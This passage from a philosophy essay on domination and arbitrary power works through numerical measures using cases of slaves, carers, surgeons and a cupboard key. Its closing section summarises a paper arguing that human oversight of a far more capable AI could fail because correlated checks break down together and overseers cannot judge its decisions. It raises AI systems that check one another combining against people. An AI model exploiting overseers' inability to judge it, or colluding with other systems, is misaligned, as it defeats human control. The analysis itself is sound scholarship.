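We could represent this by counting encounters. Suppose each man meets 100 strangers in the following month. The slaveholder might be at the mercy of one of them, while the escaped man is at the mercy of all 100, since any of them could have him seized. To isolate the effect of status, we could also imagine two people swapping social positions but keeping their strength, money and weapons, and see how much power shifts from one to the other. Such a count would still miss part of Gädeke's concern, because the women in her example have also lost the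 authority to say what happened to them, which is not just another outcome that men control.

Blunt objects to a related view, on which domination requires an officially recognised institution, because it would exclude people whom traffickers hold in debt bondage but no law treats as slaves. Gädeke can avoid much of this objection because she includes informal norms, and traffickers often choose victims whom others already look down on. But suppose a man keeps a stranger locked in his cellar for ten years, against every law and norm of his society. It would be strange to say that he doesn't dominate her and has only had a long opportunity.

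Social structure does not settle whether a power is arbitrary either. Gädeke notes that a judge's power also comes from social structure, and that whether it dominates anyone depends on effective controls. Her account therefore has to be combined with one of the others. Dan and Clara's agreement shows why this is useful. A right to the key protects Clara if she and Dan are equals, but gives her no protection if Dan is her husband and no court will listen to a wife.

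### Wrongs that go unpunished

Moralised accounts start from what people owe one another. The *Encyclopedia* suggests, as a first attempt, that one person dominates another if he can wrong her with impunity. Philosophers who take this approach differ over which wrongs matter. Ian Shapiro, for example, would leave most decisions about children to their parents, but not the decision to deny them education or health care.

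The matching measure would again take the worst case but count only losses that wrong the person. It would ignore a stranger's power to take the last seat in a café, as most people would want. It would also set a baseline for Arnold's medicine supplier, whose refusal to sell would inflict a loss only if he owed the sick person the medicine.

But someone must then settle the moral question before measuring anything, even in the cupboard example. Refusing Clara the key tomorrow would leave her worse off by 6 and plainly wrong her. Giving in tonight would leave her worse off by another 4, but it is less clear that Dan wrongs her by giving her what she is begging for. The disagreement is much larger when an employer and a union dispute what counts as a decent wage. Common opinion may not help, because domination may have shaped people's views about what is wrong.

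The table applies the five accounts to Dan and Clara, assuming that they are social equals.

| What must constrain the power | What a measure could calculate | If only goodwill binds Dan | If Clara can enforce her terms | What the measure cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rules | The worst result the rules leave open | −4 | 6 | Who should make the rules |
| Clara's interests | The largest shortfall from her best result | 10 | 0 | Which interests count |
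| Clara's control | The smallest share of her instructions that Dan would follow | 0 | 1 | Which instructions count |
| Equal status | The power that Dan gains from his social position | 0 | 0 | Whose account people believe |
| Moral duties | The largest loss that would wrong her | 6 or 10 | 0 | What is wrong |

Four of the accounts distinguish a friend whom Clara can hold to the agreement from one she can only hope will keep it. The status account does not, because Dan's power comes from the key, not from his place in society.

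### Parents, carers and surgeons

Some feminist critics think republicans make caring relationships look suspect. One of them, the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, proposes that only actual or attempted arbitrary interference should count as domination. Eva Kittay similarly holds that a carer with much more power than a dependent person dominates him only if she abuses that power.

Both proposals imply that no kind carer dominates the person they care for, but they also imply that a kindly slave owner doesn't dominate his slaves. Victoria Costa adds a case closer to Friedman's and Kittay's concerns, in which a woman avoids interference by flattering a man or staying out of his way. If domination requires interference or an attempt at it, he doesn't dominate her when she succeeds.

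When Pettit concedes that even caring parents dominate their children, he is describing a world without law. Republicans who take sanctions into account can argue, as many feminists have, that laws against abuse reduce domination in the home. In Lovett's terms, these laws help to make the carers who would do harm ignorable.

Young children are the hardest case for measures of control, because a baby gives no instructions and cannot leave. Other adults have to protect its interests. Suppose neglect does a child 10 units of harm for every month it lasts, and a visiting nurse would always notice and stop it. With monthly visits, the parents can inflict at most 10 units of harm. With yearly visits they can inflict up to 120, and without any visits, up to 2,160 by the time the child is 18.

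These figures are the same for loving and cruel parents, which is what Friedman and Kittay object to. But the figures measure how much protection the child would have if the parents changed, so they don't imply that loving parents have done anything wrong. The remedy is to arrange visits, not to discourage love. Daily inspections would reduce the possible loss to about a third of a point, but they would also give officials a great deal of power over the family.

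An old man in a care home can say what he wants, so control matters more for him. A formal right to complain may still add little. If he can't write and has to ask his carer to post the letter, a cruel carer will throw it away. The right then works only when his carer is kind and he doesn't need it, so its worst-case reliability is zero.

A surgeon can do irreversible harm, so a patient's safety depends partly on who else is in the room. Suppose a patient has a 95 per cent chance of surviving with an operation and a 40 per cent chance without it. If her surgeon tried to kill her, his colleagues would notice in time and finish the operation properly nine times out of ten. Her guarantee would be 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent. This is well above her 40 per cent chance without the operation, so she passes the test for legitimate reliance. If everyone in the room would side with the surgeon,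 her guarantee would be zero, like that of a slave whose owner may kill her.

This calculation leaves out the threat of prison, because the worst possible surgeon would not care about it. We can include deterrence by calculating the guarantee separately for each penalty a surgeon might be willing to accept. If a patient is alone with a surgeon who would face a life sentence for killing her, her guarantee is 95 per cent unless he would accept that sentence, in which case it is zero. For the slave whose owner may lawfully kill her, the guarantee is zero even if her owner would accept no penalty.

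If we give the whole range, we don't have to choose how hostile the powerful person might be. This kind of measure lets us distinguish the patient from the slave without assuming that surgeons are kinder than owners. We still have to judge whether anyone needs to plan for a surgeon who would accept life in prison for harming a patient.

### When the checker cannot judge

The nurse can protect a child only if she recognises neglect, and the colleagues can protect a patient only if they know what the surgeon should be doing. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* argues that theories of legitimate power take this kind of ability for granted. The assumption would fail for an AI system far more capable than the people overseeing it.

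The paper draws a contrast with central banks. Most legislators know less about monetary policy than central bankers do, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them. If the bank's reasoning is hard to follow, the other checks still work. With a vastly more capable system, the checks could all fail together, because people might be unable to tell whether its explanations were good, whether it had caused the results they saw or when to sanction it.

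Checks are much less effective together when they aren't independent. If each of three independent checks misses one bad decision in ten, all three miss only one in 1,000. But if they all depend on the same reviewers' understanding, a decision that the reviewers misunderstand can get past every check, and all three may miss as many as one in ten.

The paper adds that a formal power to overrule a system is not enough if people lack the practical ability to use it. People who could block any of its decisions would still gain little if they couldn't tell good decisions from bad ones. Suppose a good decision is worth 10 to them, a bad one −10 and a blocked one 0. The table compares an overseer who can usually tell good decisions from bad ones with two who cannot.

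| Overseer | Average result if every decision is good | Average result if every decision is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks 5 per cent of good decisions and 90 per cent of bad ones | 9.5 | −1 |
| Blocks half of all decisions | 5 | −5 |
| Blocks 90 per cent of all decisions | 1 | −1 |

An overseer who cannot judge the system's decisions can match the competent overseer's protection only by giving up nearly all the system's benefit. Her veto limits the system's power, but she can't use it to make the system follow her instructions or serve her interests.

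Some AI systems are hard for people to check for other reasons. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely offenders are to commit further crimes. The developer kept the program's workings hidden as a trade secret, so disclosure could have opened them to inspection. Hamilton's concerns about advertising and social media algorithms are mostly about companies that users cannot hold to account. Better laws could help with both problems, but they would not make reasoning intelligible if no human could follow it.

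One objection is that the paper's conclusion is circular, because the paper judges a superhuman system by standards that already require people to understand whoever governs them. The paper replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, since central banks do well on accountability while emergency powers are harder to reconcile with them. This shows that not everything fails the standards, but it doesn't show that they are the right ones for AI.

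A more practical reply is that people can often judge results without following the reasoning behind them. Someone who can't solve a sudoku can still check the finished grid. The paper accepts that this may work in some areas and suggests limiting such systems to matters where people can assess the outcomes. It also suggests having several systems check one another, but people would then need some assurance that the systems would not combine against them. This is the coalition problem again, except that the members' plans might be harder to detect.
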